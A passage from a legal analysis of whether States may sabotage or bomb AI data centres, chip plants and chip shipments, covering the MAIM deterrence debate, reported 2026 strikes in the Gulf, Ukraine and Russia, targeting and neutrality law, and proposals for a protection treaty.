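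In one respect, a State that attacked a data centre would have a better argument than Israel had in 1981. Iraq had accepted international inspections of its reactor, and the Security Council relied on this when it condemned Israel's attack. No inspectorate exists for AI, so the attacker could say that it had no peaceful way to check what the data centre was being used for. The Council's later practice is also less clear. It did not condemn Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 or the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But this does not mean that it approved of them, especially when the United States can veto a resolution against itself.

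### The proponents' reply and the later criticism

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called MAIM's threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence against it. They argue that a State that waited until its rival had superintelligence might no longer be able to defend itself, even with nuclear weapons. They also expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

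Some lawyers accept a version of this argument. They regard an attack as imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is some way off. But they still require good evidence that the other State intends to attack, and an attempt to build a powerful system doesn't prove this. The prediction about norms may turn out to be right, but a State can't rely on a rule that other States haven't yet accepted.

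Evidence is also the weak point in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that estimates of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that rivals may disagree about who is ahead. A government could bomb a data centre over a breakthrough that never happened. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and regular talks.

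Hendrycks and Khoja propose to treat fully automated AI research as the main red line. Critics object that a developer can automate its research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. They reply that an ambiguous line can also deter, and that the law often uses vague words such as "reasonable". This is true, but under MAIM the saboteur alone decides whether the line has been crossed, whereas a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides.

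Secrecy causes another legal problem. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because the victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. A State that stays anonymous may avoid the consequences of sabotage, but it can hardly claim a legal justification, since a State that relies on self-defence must report to the Security Council and one that takes countermeasures must normally give notice.

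Delaney has since estimated how likely MAIM is to work as a description. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but Delaney takes the idea seriously and still thinks it will probably fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage.

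They also note that AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival States could no longer observe and interfere with them. No law on data centres makes that distinction. The British and European rules require operators to protect their systems from everyone, so an operator could hardly justify weak security by saying it was meant to give a foreign intelligence service access.

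The idea has nevertheless reached mainstream policy debate. In August 2026 CNAS published a piece by Jacob Stokes, a former American official, urging the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline exaggerates his position, because he describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option.

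Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to agreements that States can verify. Such an agreement would fill the main legal gap in their proposal. If States agreed not to automate AI research beyond a certain point, a State that went further would be in breach, and the others could lawfully respond with countermeasures. These could include some kinds of cyber sabotage, but bombing the data centre would still be unlawful.

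## Attacks on data centres, chip plants and shipments in war

Once two States are at war, bombing a data centre can be lawful, because the law of armed conflict allows each side to destroy the other's military objectives and a data centre can become one. The same rules bind both sides, whoever started the war, so even a State defending itself can commit war crimes.

### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Soon afterwards a drone that apparently landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, though it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems soaked the equipment. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working in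 the Emirates. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites, although most customers had used copies to recover elsewhere (Mint's *Decoded*).

On 11 March a missile hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. An account from Georgia Tech, an American university, says US or Israeli forces apparently carried out the strike. It also cites a press report of another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April, and an Iranian claim to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. These later attacks are less certain. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*, written after Iran's threats of that week, found that Iran had not yet gone beyond its first strikes.

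In September, Russia began a systematic campaign against data centres and telecommunications sites. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* lists attacks on about a dozen of them, mostly in Kyiv. The attacks on 23 September disrupted internet access for some 100,000 households. The next day Russia hit Parkovyi, reputedly the country's largest data centre, and on 25 September it permanently shut down Cosmonova's data centre. The wider attack on Kyiv that day killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). The hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv site, but Scientific American reported that only about one customer in twenty noticed, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

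Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 18 October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex (Russia's main search and cloud company), a Sberbank facility still under construction, and a data centre of the social network VK (Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*). The first strike, at Sasovo in the Ryazan region, started a fire and temporarily shut the site down completely but injured no one, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The three Yandex sites held supercomputers with Nvidia A100 processors, which sanctions make hard to replace. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the university research group DIESL, counts the three sites among Yandex's six large data centres and reports that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors.

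### The two-part test

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the targeting rules most fully. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but its main rules bind them as customary law.

Under Article 52, an object is a *military objective* only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Anything else is a civilian object, and armed forces may not attack it.

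An ordinary data centre is not military by nature, but it can become a military objective through its *use* (what it does now) or its *purpose* (what the enemy intends to do with it). It would qualify if it stored military intelligence, supported operational planning or ran AI for the armed forces, but not if it only kept the personnel files of park rangers. The particular building under attack must serve the armed forces, so a contract between its owner and a defence ministry is not enough. For example, the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but this does not make every data centre they own a military objective.

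Attackers must therefore assess each building separately. Ukraine faced this objection in July 2026, when its drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight workers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone parts. That could justify attacking those two, but the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that they have only a shareholder in common with the company's other warehouses. The parts of an air-defence network, by contrast, share a military function.

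The advantage from an attack must be concrete and military. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including pressure on the enemy to negotiate. If the army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one copy still offers some advantage, but a small one, which makes civilian harm harder to justify.

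The United States reads the first condition more widely than most States do, to include objects that help the enemy sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it. Schmitt rejects this view because almost any productive business would qualify. The dispute matters for Bank Sepah, which absorbed several banks linked to Iran's armed forces around 2020. If its servers were used only to pay soldiers' wages, most lawyers would probably regard them as civilian. The wider reading is also risky for the United States, because its companies own most of the world's large cloud data centres and an enemy could use the same reading to justify attacking them.

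### When the attacker isn't sure

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the real reason, the attack was unlawful, because a commander has to establish what a building is before attacking it.

Under the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's law of war manual shares, a commander who doubts whether a building is a military target must presume that it is civilian. He doesn't need the proof that a criminal court would demand before he attacks, but he needs enough reliable information for a reasonable commander to conclude that the building is a military target. How much is enough depends partly on the value of the target and on the harm to civilians if he is wrong.

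Attackers will often be unsure whether a data centre is a military target, because operators seldom reveal which customers use which building. This secrecy protects the customers from burglars and spies. In war, it also means that an attacker without good intelligence must normally refrain from attacking the building.

### Civilian servers in a military building

Suppose Portugal and Ruritania are at war, and a server hall in Lisbon has forty rows of servers. Four rows run software that selects targets for the Portuguese army, and the other thirty-six serve banks and hospitals. Lawyers call the building a *dual-use object* because it has both military and civilian uses. On the majority view, the four rows make the whole building a military objective.

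Ruritania must still respect *proportionality*. It may not attack if it expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There are two views on whether the thirty-six civilian rows count:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target. Ruritania would have to count injuries to the technicians and damage next door, but not the loss of the civilian servers.
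- The ICRC would count those servers as civilian damage and require Ruritania to spare them if it feasibly could.

The ICRC's view seems better suited to cloud computing, where a small military customer could otherwise strip protection from a great deal of civilian equipment. But it may have little practical effect. Lawfare notes that operators may separate military from civilian data by software while keeping both on the same physical infrastructure. If the army's work moves between rows of servers, Ruritania may be unable to identify any of them as purely civilian. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* proposes examining the building, the servers and the data separately, but a bomb can't hit one without affecting the others.

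The case is simpler when military and civilian users occupy separate buildings. If an AI company has eight halls on one campus and the army uses one, the other seven remain civilian objects. Schmitt would go further and protect the civilian part of a single building if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part.

On either view of the building, Ruritania has to count foreseeable injuries elsewhere. That includes the deaths of patients whose hospitals lose their records, but not a week without taxi apps, because the rule disregards inconvenience. Any injuries caused by the glucose monitors that failed after the Yandex strikes would count if Ukraine could have foreseen them, but an attacker rarely knows that a particular hall supports a medical device. Lawyers disagree about whether a system's loss of function counts as damage when nobody is hurt and nothing breaks.

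An attacker must also take *feasible precautions*. In the ICRC's view, Ruritania should use a cyber operation instead of bombing the hall if it could shut the army out of its four rows that way and gain the same advantage. An attacker must give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. In April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards told employees of American technology companies to stay away from their workplaces. Such a warning may save lives, but it does not make a civilian office a lawful target.

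Portugal, too, must take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, which could mean keeping the army's servers in a separate building. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and when North Korean hackers attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that such peacetime choices about location and protection may determine the risk civilians face later. Even if Portugal ignores this duty, Ruritania must still respect proportionality.

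### Is data an object?

The targeting rules protect civilian "objects", a word that clearly includes servers. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought the word excludes data, because data is intangible. Israel agrees. France treats civilian content data as protected, and other lawyers argue that whatever an enemy can alter and destroy should count as an object.

The answer affects how much of the harm from the Amazon strikes counts legally. If data is an object, the files that customers permanently lost are themselves civilian damage. If it isn't, an attacker counts only the burned servers and any physical harm that results from losing the files. The difference is greater for malware that erases hospital records but leaves the machines working, because there may be no physical damage.

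CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a teaching case from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, distinguishes between military data, essential civilian data and enemy propaganda. If all data counted as objects, deleting propaganda could be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Some lawyers would therefore protect only data that civilians depend on, such as medical, tax and land records. That seems sensible, but States have not agreed on it.

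### Three AI data centres

A data centre that *runs AI for the armed forces* is the easiest case. If its processors analyse drone footage or select targets, stopping them directly weakens military operations, so the centre is a military objective. Any dispute is about whether an attack would be proportionate and whether the attacker took the required precautions.

A data centre is not a lawful target merely because it trained a model now in military use. Under Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes, the centre's military use must be current or planned. Once the army has copied the finished model to its own servers, destroying the centre does not stop the army from using the model. Similarly, an arms factory that has switched to making tractors is no longer a military target.

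But AI companies rarely train only one model. If the data centre is retraining the army's model on the latest battlefield data, it contributes to military action now. If it is training a general commercial model that the army may buy next year, the case resembles that of the Wildberries stock. Schmitt considers ordinary electronic parts civilian until the armed forces have bought them or someone has definitely committed them to military production. By the same reasoning, an attacker would need reliable evidence that the next model was going to the army, and the army's high opinion of the current model wouldn't be enough.

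A data centre with no known military customer is civilian. Its processors could run targeting software, as a university's could, but that capacity alone doesn't make either a target. The general importance of AI to national power doesn't make the centre a target either, unless one accepts the American view that objects sustaining a war effort can be attacked, and interprets it very broadly.

### Did the 2026 strikes break the law?

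Whether the Amazon sites were lawful targets depends on facts that nobody has published. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force was using them. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so the sites are unlikely to have held its secret files. It is more plausible that they ran military AI, because a nearby data centre responds faster. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) cites reports that AI helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, but this does not show where the computing took place. Unless Iran had good information that it has not published, its strikes on the two Emirati sites were attacks on civilian objects.

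Russia's Defence Ministry said that Parkovyi and the Kyivstar telecommunications sites provided communications and computing for Ukraine's forces. It also claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence used one of the sites Russia struck, according to *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026). Such claims are believable for some telecommunications sites in a country at war, but less so for a campaign that hit most of the large data centres in one city within about two weeks. That pattern suggests Russia was attacking a sector rather than judging each building separately, as the law requires.

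Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. That aim could be lawful, but it needs separate evidence for Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thinks the strikes probably broke the law. Zelensky said social networks had become less "toxic" since the attacks, but Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, points out that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not make a data centre a military objective.

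The Sberbank facility is the hardest of these targets to justify. It was still under construction, so it had no current military use, and Ukraine would need reliable evidence that the Russian armed forces were going to use it.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications both governments have offered. According to the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, Milanovic and Schmitt think the Ukrainian strikes may be unlawful because Kyiv has not confirmed any military use of the sites. ANNA News is not a neutral source on the article, but the point about evidence is sound, though limited. The legal test is what commanders reasonably believed when they attacked, and their government's silence doesn't prove that they had no intelligence.

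Retaliation does not justify attacking a civilian data centre. A senior official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game" (Russi, in *Data Center Strikes*). The law recognises *reprisals*, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. But Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. If the Yandex sites were military objectives, Ukraine did not need to justify the attacks as reprisals. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains that a lawful attack is not a reprisal, even if the motive is revenge.

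### Power and water

An attacker may prefer to hit the infrastructure that keeps a data centre running. A substation that supplies a hall running military AI contributes to military action and can be a target. If the strike would also black out the town, the attacker must take account of people who depend on electric pumps and ventilators.

Drinking water and some power supplies have extra protection. Armed forces may not attack drinking-water installations to deny civilians water. Even where an installation directly supports military action, they may not leave civilians so short of water that they starve or have to move. This matters in the Gulf, where a data centre's cooling system may share desalinated water with a city. Additional Protocol I also restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces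 and cause severe civilian losses. With narrow exceptions, it forbids attacks on other military objectives at or near such a site if they could have the same result. An AI data centre built beside a nuclear power reactor could therefore gain some protection.

### Chip plants

The strikes on Kremniy El, a microelectronics plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, show how the test applies to chip plants. Ukrainian drones hit it in October 2024 and again in January 2025, when the company suspended production. Ukrainian officials say the plant's components go into Pantsir air-defence systems and Iskander missiles. If so, the plant makes an effective contribution to military action, and stopping it offers a definite advantage because Russia can't easily buy replacements. The case for attacking it is much stronger than for attacking Yandex.

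A TSMC plant that makes processors for phones, cars and AI companies is harder to classify. Some of its chips may end up in weapons, but an attacker would need evidence that this particular plant was supplying the armed forces or weapons makers. A leading-edge chip takes months to make, and installing it in a working weapon takes longer still. The military advantage from a strike need not be immediate, but in a short war, hitting the plant might not affect the fighting at all.

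Chip plants also hold toxic and flammable gases. An attacker who expects a leak to reach a neighbouring town must count the civilian casualties there when judging whether the attack is proportionate. The special rule on installations containing dangerous forces covers only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, so it does not protect chip plants.

### Stopping and sinking ships that carry chips

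In peacetime, almost no foreign warship could legally board the Panama-flagged ship that carried a rack of AI servers from Taiwan towards Frankfurt. In war, the fighting States, or *belligerents*, have much wider powers. The usual guide to these powers is the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, which naval officers and lawyers drew up. It isn't a treaty, but many navies use it.

*Contraband* means goods bound for enemy territory that the enemy could use in the war. Suppose Ruritania is at war with Germany and has put AI processors on its published list of contraband. A Ruritanian warship that reasonably suspects the Panamanian ship of carrying the rack may stop and search it outside neutral waters. The planned stop in Singapore makes no difference, because the rack's final destination is Germany. The warship may take the ship into port, where a *prize court* decides whether Ruritania can keep the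 ship and the rack.

| Ruritania's power | German merchant ship | Neutral merchant ship |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | Yes, outside neutral waters | Yes, outside neutral waters, on reasonable suspicion |
| Capture | Yes, whatever it carries | Yes, if it carries contraband or breaks a blockade |
| Attack | Only if it becomes a military objective, for example by resisting capture or carrying military materials | Only in limited cases, such as clearly refusing to stop after a warning while carrying contraband, or carrying military materials |

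A warship may therefore stop a neutral ship for carrying a commercial server rack, but may not sink it for that reason alone. If the ship is carrying guidance computers to the German army, Ruritania may have grounds to attack. It must first warn the ship where circumstances permit, and the expected harm to the crew and the other cargo must not be excessive. Similar rules apply to the cargo aircraft. A military pilot who reasonably suspects a neutral cargo plane of carrying contraband may order it to land for inspection, but may not shoot it down merely because it is carrying processors.

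If China and Taiwan were at war, the law of contraband would be of little use to China in stopping Taiwan's chip exports, because it covers goods going to the enemy and these chips would be going to neutral customers. The Chinese navy could capture Taiwanese ships, but it would need a *blockade* to stop neutral ships from carrying chips out. China would have to declare the blockade publicly, use enough force to make it effective, and apply it to the ships of all countries. China might also argue that this was a civil war and that the law of naval warfare applied differently, since it regards Taiwan as its own territory.

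### Data centres in neutral countries

The Hague Conventions of 1907 make a neutral State's territory inviolable. Belligerents may not fight there, and the neutral State may not let them use it as a base. Many governments accept that if the neutral State can't or won't stop one side from breaking these rules, the other side may take necessary steps against the violation.

Just Security accepts that Iranian attacks on US bases in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain might have raised a question of neutrality. But Iran also bombed places there with no American military presence, including the data centres, and so started an armed conflict with both countries. The targeting rules therefore applied in full.

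The law is harder to apply when a company in a neutral State serves one side. The Israeli army reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until 2025, when Microsoft cut off the unit responsible. Under the Hague rules, a neutral State need not stop belligerents from using privately owned telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike. This rule could naturally extend to stored data. A data centre used to analyse the calls and suggest whom to bomb is less like a cable, and it is unclear how the rules apply to it.

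Even if such a data centre met the test for a military objective, a missile fired at it would also be a use of force against the Netherlands. The attacker would need a justification under the UN Charter as well as a lawful target. Hosting another country's government data would not by itself provide that justification, so governments can gain legal protection by moving their systems abroad. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, whereas sanctions and Russia's own data policies have concentrated Russian systems at home.

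### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed more than thirty people, including children, and wounded around 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the operation.

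Israel is a party to the most directly relevant treaty, the 1996 amended protocol on mines and booby traps. Article 7 forbids booby traps and similar devices in the form of apparently harmless portable objects specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. A pager with explosive built into its battery seems to fit this description closely. Defenders of the operation argue that the pagers were military equipment that Hezbollah issued to its members, or that Israel adapted existing devices rather than constructing new ones. The second argument looks weak if the makers built the batteries to contain explosives. Proportionality is a separate problem, because nobody could know who was near each pager when it exploded.

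A power supply or a single accelerator card is portable, unlike a 1,500-kilogram rack, so hiding a bomb in one and shipping it to an enemy data centre would probably break the same rule, even if the data centre were a military objective. The rule doesn't cover altered firmware that makes processors overheat, because it involves no explosive. In war, an armed force could lawfully use such firmware to sabotage a military shipment if it took feasible precautions to keep the racks from reaching a hospital instead.

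### Who could try the attackers

Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). So is launching an attack knowing that civilian harm will be clearly excessive. These crimes are harder to prove than a breach by the State, because the prosecutor must show what the accused knew. A commander who honestly but carelessly mistook a civilian data centre for a military one might be innocent, even though his government had broken the law. The Statute doesn't define "object", so the dispute over whether data counts as one arises here too. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) notes that Russian hackers have used more than 15 kinds of data-destroying malware during the war.

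Whether the ICC has jurisdiction differs from strike to strike:

- *Russian strikes on Kyiv.* The Court has jurisdiction because they took place in Ukraine, which accepted its authority over crimes since 2014 and became a full member in 2025. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over attacks on Ukraine's electricity network, a close precedent for data centres.
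- *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank.* Russia is not a member. Ukraine is, but on joining it refused the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. Lawyers dispute whether its earlier acceptance still applies, so a case is unlikely.
- *Iranian strikes in the Gulf and the missile that hit Tehran.* Iran, Israel, the United States, Bahrain and the Emirates are all outside the Court. It could act only if the country where the strike took place accepted its jurisdiction, or if the Security Council referred the case, which the United States or Russia could veto.

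National courts can fill some of these gaps, because any State may try war crimes. German law allows such trials wherever the crime took place, although prosecutors have more discretion to drop a case with no link to Germany. The Hamburg trial over the Nord Stream pipelines concerns the war crime of attacking civilian objects. If the judges decide what makes energy infrastructure a military target, prosecutors could apply their reasoning to a drone commander who had burned a data centre and later travelled to Germany. Germany would first have to arrest the commander, and serving heads of State and foreign ministers would still have immunity there.

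## What a dedicated protection treaty could contain

The law of armed conflict protects a data centre no more than any other civilian building, and peacetime treaties protect it only if it fits a category created for something else. The 2026 strikes led to calls for rules that name data centres. No government appears to have published a draft, so the convention that protects nuclear material is the best guide to what such a treaty might contain.

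### Calls for a new framework

*The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026), published three months after the Gulf strikes, argued that data centres and seabed cables need an international legal framework. Governments would still have to negotiate its obligations. ISACA's *The grey zone threat to AI sovereignty* reports that the coastal States of the Baltic and North Sea have issued a narrower statement on closing the legal gaps that let saboteurs damage cables without consequence, but such a statement is not legally binding.

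Some researchers doubt that missing law is the main problem. *Protecting the Arteries of AI*, a 2026 paper on cables, describes an "action gap" in which legal tools exist but many are reluctant to use them. This is a fair criticism of flag States that never prosecute under their cable laws, but less so of Finland, which had no clear right to board the *Eagle S* in its economic zone.

The most detailed earlier proposal, Pawlak and Géry's *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure* (2024), covers only cyber operations. It suggests two kinds of obligation. The first would require States to set security standards for operators, make attacks a crime, share information and help each other during an incident. The second would forbid States to carry out cyber operations against one another's critical infrastructure. Pawlak and Géry think governments are more likely to agree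 on the first.

Each State could decide which of its facilities the first kind of rule covered. Governments would have to supervise every facility they listed, and Pawlak and Géry expect the cost to discourage them from listing everything. Under a 2016 EU directive, most member States named fewer than 500 essential operators, but Finland named almost 11,000 and had to oversee them all. A ban on attacks would need a tighter definition, based either on named types of infrastructure or on the harm to the public. If the ban had a separate list, governments could add facilities to it without having to supervise them, so it would be better to use one list for both.

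Under this proposal, States would have to act against a hacker who switched off the cooling in Lisbon, but not against the arsonist. The UN's work has a similar gap. Its permanent forum on the security of information technology first met in March 2026. Vijay writes in an essay for the International Institute of Communications that two decades of diplomacy have concentrated almost entirely on the digital side, while the physical side has lagged.

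### The nuclear-material convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and at first mainly covered civilian material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of them and took effect only in May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). If a treaty on AI hardware took as long to take effect, several generations of chips would go without its protection.

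The amended text, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, also defines sabotage, although Watkin's count of treaty provisions that use the word omits this one. The definition covers only deliberate acts that could endanger people or the environment through radiation, so it would need more rewriting for data centres than most other parts of the convention.

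| Part | Nuclear convention | Possible rule for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at home | Each State must protect facilities and material against theft and sabotage, through laws, a regulator and duties on licence holders | The same for data centres and chip plants above a set size, including their substations, water mains and gas stores |
| Transit | Exporting States must obtain assurances of protection and normally tell transit States in advance; the most dangerous material travels under escort | The same assurances and notice for large consignments, with a signed record at every handover; escorts for lithography machines and whole clusters of servers |
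| Warning | A State that knows of a credible threat to another State's facility must take steps to inform it as soon as possible | The same |
| Crime | Attacks on a facility that cause, or are likely to cause, death, injury or substantial damage through radiation | Deliberately damaging or disabling a facility or shipment, by any means, if this causes major economic loss or a long interruption |
| Prosecution | A State that finds a suspect must extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors; a political motive is no ground for refusing extradition | The same |

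The protection duty would set an international minimum where national rules now leave gaps. An AI company's private training hall can fall outside the EU's data centre rules, and a chip manufacturer can comply with them while leaving its water main unguarded. The nuclear text lets each State match its measures to the threat and the likely consequences, and requires its twelve principles only so far as is "reasonable and practicable". Even this soft standard would help an investor in arbitration. If Bahrain had signed a treaty containing it, Amazon could compare Bahrain's conduct with a written list instead of arguing about what a well-run government does.

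The transit rules for plutonium depend on quantity. Shipments of two kilograms or more require constant escorts and close contact with armed or police response forces. For smaller amounts, the sender, carrier and receiver need only agree in advance where and when responsibility passes between them. The second rule would be enough for most servers. A signed inspection at each handover would show whether someone had tampered with the $3 million rack at sea or in a warehouse on its way from Taiwan to Frankfurt.

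The transit rules could also cover shipments from Taiwan, which could not join a treaty open only to States. Article 4 forbids parties to import nuclear material from a non-party without assurances that it will be protected as required in transit. If the new treaty said "territory" instead of "State", German buyers could ask Taiwan for the same assurances without raising the question of its status.

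The new offence would make the largest difference. The Canadian electrician who ruined the rack with salt water committed no treaty crime, and neither did the intruder who smashed servers with a hammer or shut the coolant valves by hand. Under the redraft, all three acts would have been treaty crimes if the loss was large enough. Singapore would then have to extradite the electrician or submit his case to its prosecutors. Germany could also claim jurisdiction, because Article 8 allows the importing State to do so when an offence involves international transport. The drafters should keep one exception from the nuclear text, for acts that the law of the facility's own State permits. Without it, an official who lawfully shut down a dangerous data centre might commit the offence.

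Two problems would remain. The convention gives no right to board foreign ships, so the drafters would have to add a consent procedure like the one in the 2005 protocol on attacks against ships. It also excludes military forces, much as the Terrorist Bombings Convention does, so the Nord Stream divers might fall outside the new treaty too.

It is also less obvious why governments would sign. Radiation crosses borders, so every State has an interest in the safety of its neighbour's reactor. When a data centre burns, its owner and customers bear most of the loss, and a rival government may welcome the damage. Countries that host one another's data or buy one another's chips have the strongest reason to sign, so a treaty would probably start with them.

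### A promise not to attack

A much shorter model is the agreement of December 1988 in which India and Pakistan, though enemies, promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's attack on them. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, each side must give the latitude and longitude of its reactors, fuel plants and other installations every January, but need not describe in detail what happens inside.

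The exchange has proved durable. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi on 1 January. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th consecutive exchange. Relations had been frozen since four days of fighting the previous May, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026).

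This is evidence that hostile governments can maintain a list. It is weaker evidence that the promise restrains them, because India and Pakistan both have other reasons not to bomb a reactor in a neighbouring country. Each has also questioned whether the other's list is complete, and the agreement provides no way to check. NTI reports that India repeatedly proposed extending the promise to civilian and economic targets and that Pakistan refused every time. A promise about data centres would resemble that rejected extension more than the existing agreement.

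The United States and China could still copy the format for their largest data centres and chip plants, without inspectors or new criminal offences. But the promise would bind only the two governments. It would not cover an arsonist acting privately, and a government accused of sending one could deny it and claim to have kept the promise.

### Special protection in war

Additional Protocol I gives dams and nuclear power stations special protection because an attack on them could release dangerous forces. Data centres contain no such forces, so extending the rule to them would require a different justification, probably that an attack could cut off services on which civilians' lives depend. That would cover a cloud data centre that hospitals and emergency call services rely on, but not a data centre used only to train models.

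The exception for power stations is more useful to a drafter than the rule. Under Article 56, a nuclear power station loses its special protection only if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The ordinary test for a military objective is easier to meet. If a treaty applied the stricter test to data centres, a hall that only stored an army's payroll would keep its protection. The Lisbon hall might lose it, because four of its forty rows are used to select targets for the army, which is direct support by any reading. Ruritania would still have to show that it could not cut off the army's access with a cyber operation.

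### The digital emblem

A red cross on a roof identifies the building to pilots as a hospital, but hackers can't see it, so the Red Cross is developing an electronic equivalent. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that it would mark the digital systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations. The chosen design is a cryptographic signature, a code that others can check but can't easily forge.

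The ICRC presented a prototype of the digital emblem in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing and refinement will take several more years. The technical standards are also unfinished. ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, an entry in the UN telecommunications agency's work programme, schedules a preparatory report for January 2028. States must then write the emblem into law by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or, more slowly, by negotiating a new protocol.

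The digital emblem would signal legal protection that already exists, and only for medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, so an AI company couldn't put it on its own servers. A hospital renting space in the company's data centre could mark its own systems, which might persuade a military hacker to spare them while attacking army software in the same building. The emblem would not help against a missile unless the attacker's planners had checked for it beforehand.

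Marking something as protected may also show an enemy where to strike. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people might have feared the same for ambulances in 1864, when the red cross was new, but that the emblem made them safer. The comparison is less encouraging for AI data centres, because an army gains little from destroying an ambulance but might gain a great deal from destroying a cluster of advanced processors.

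### How large, and who may see the list

A treaty needs a size threshold, or it would cover every small server room. Electrical capacity is easy to check because a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators. But new chips do more work per watt, so the same number of megawatts supports more computing power every year. The number of chips tracks computing power more closely, if the treaty converts different chips to a common unit. Neither measure suits chip plants, which the parties could list by name.

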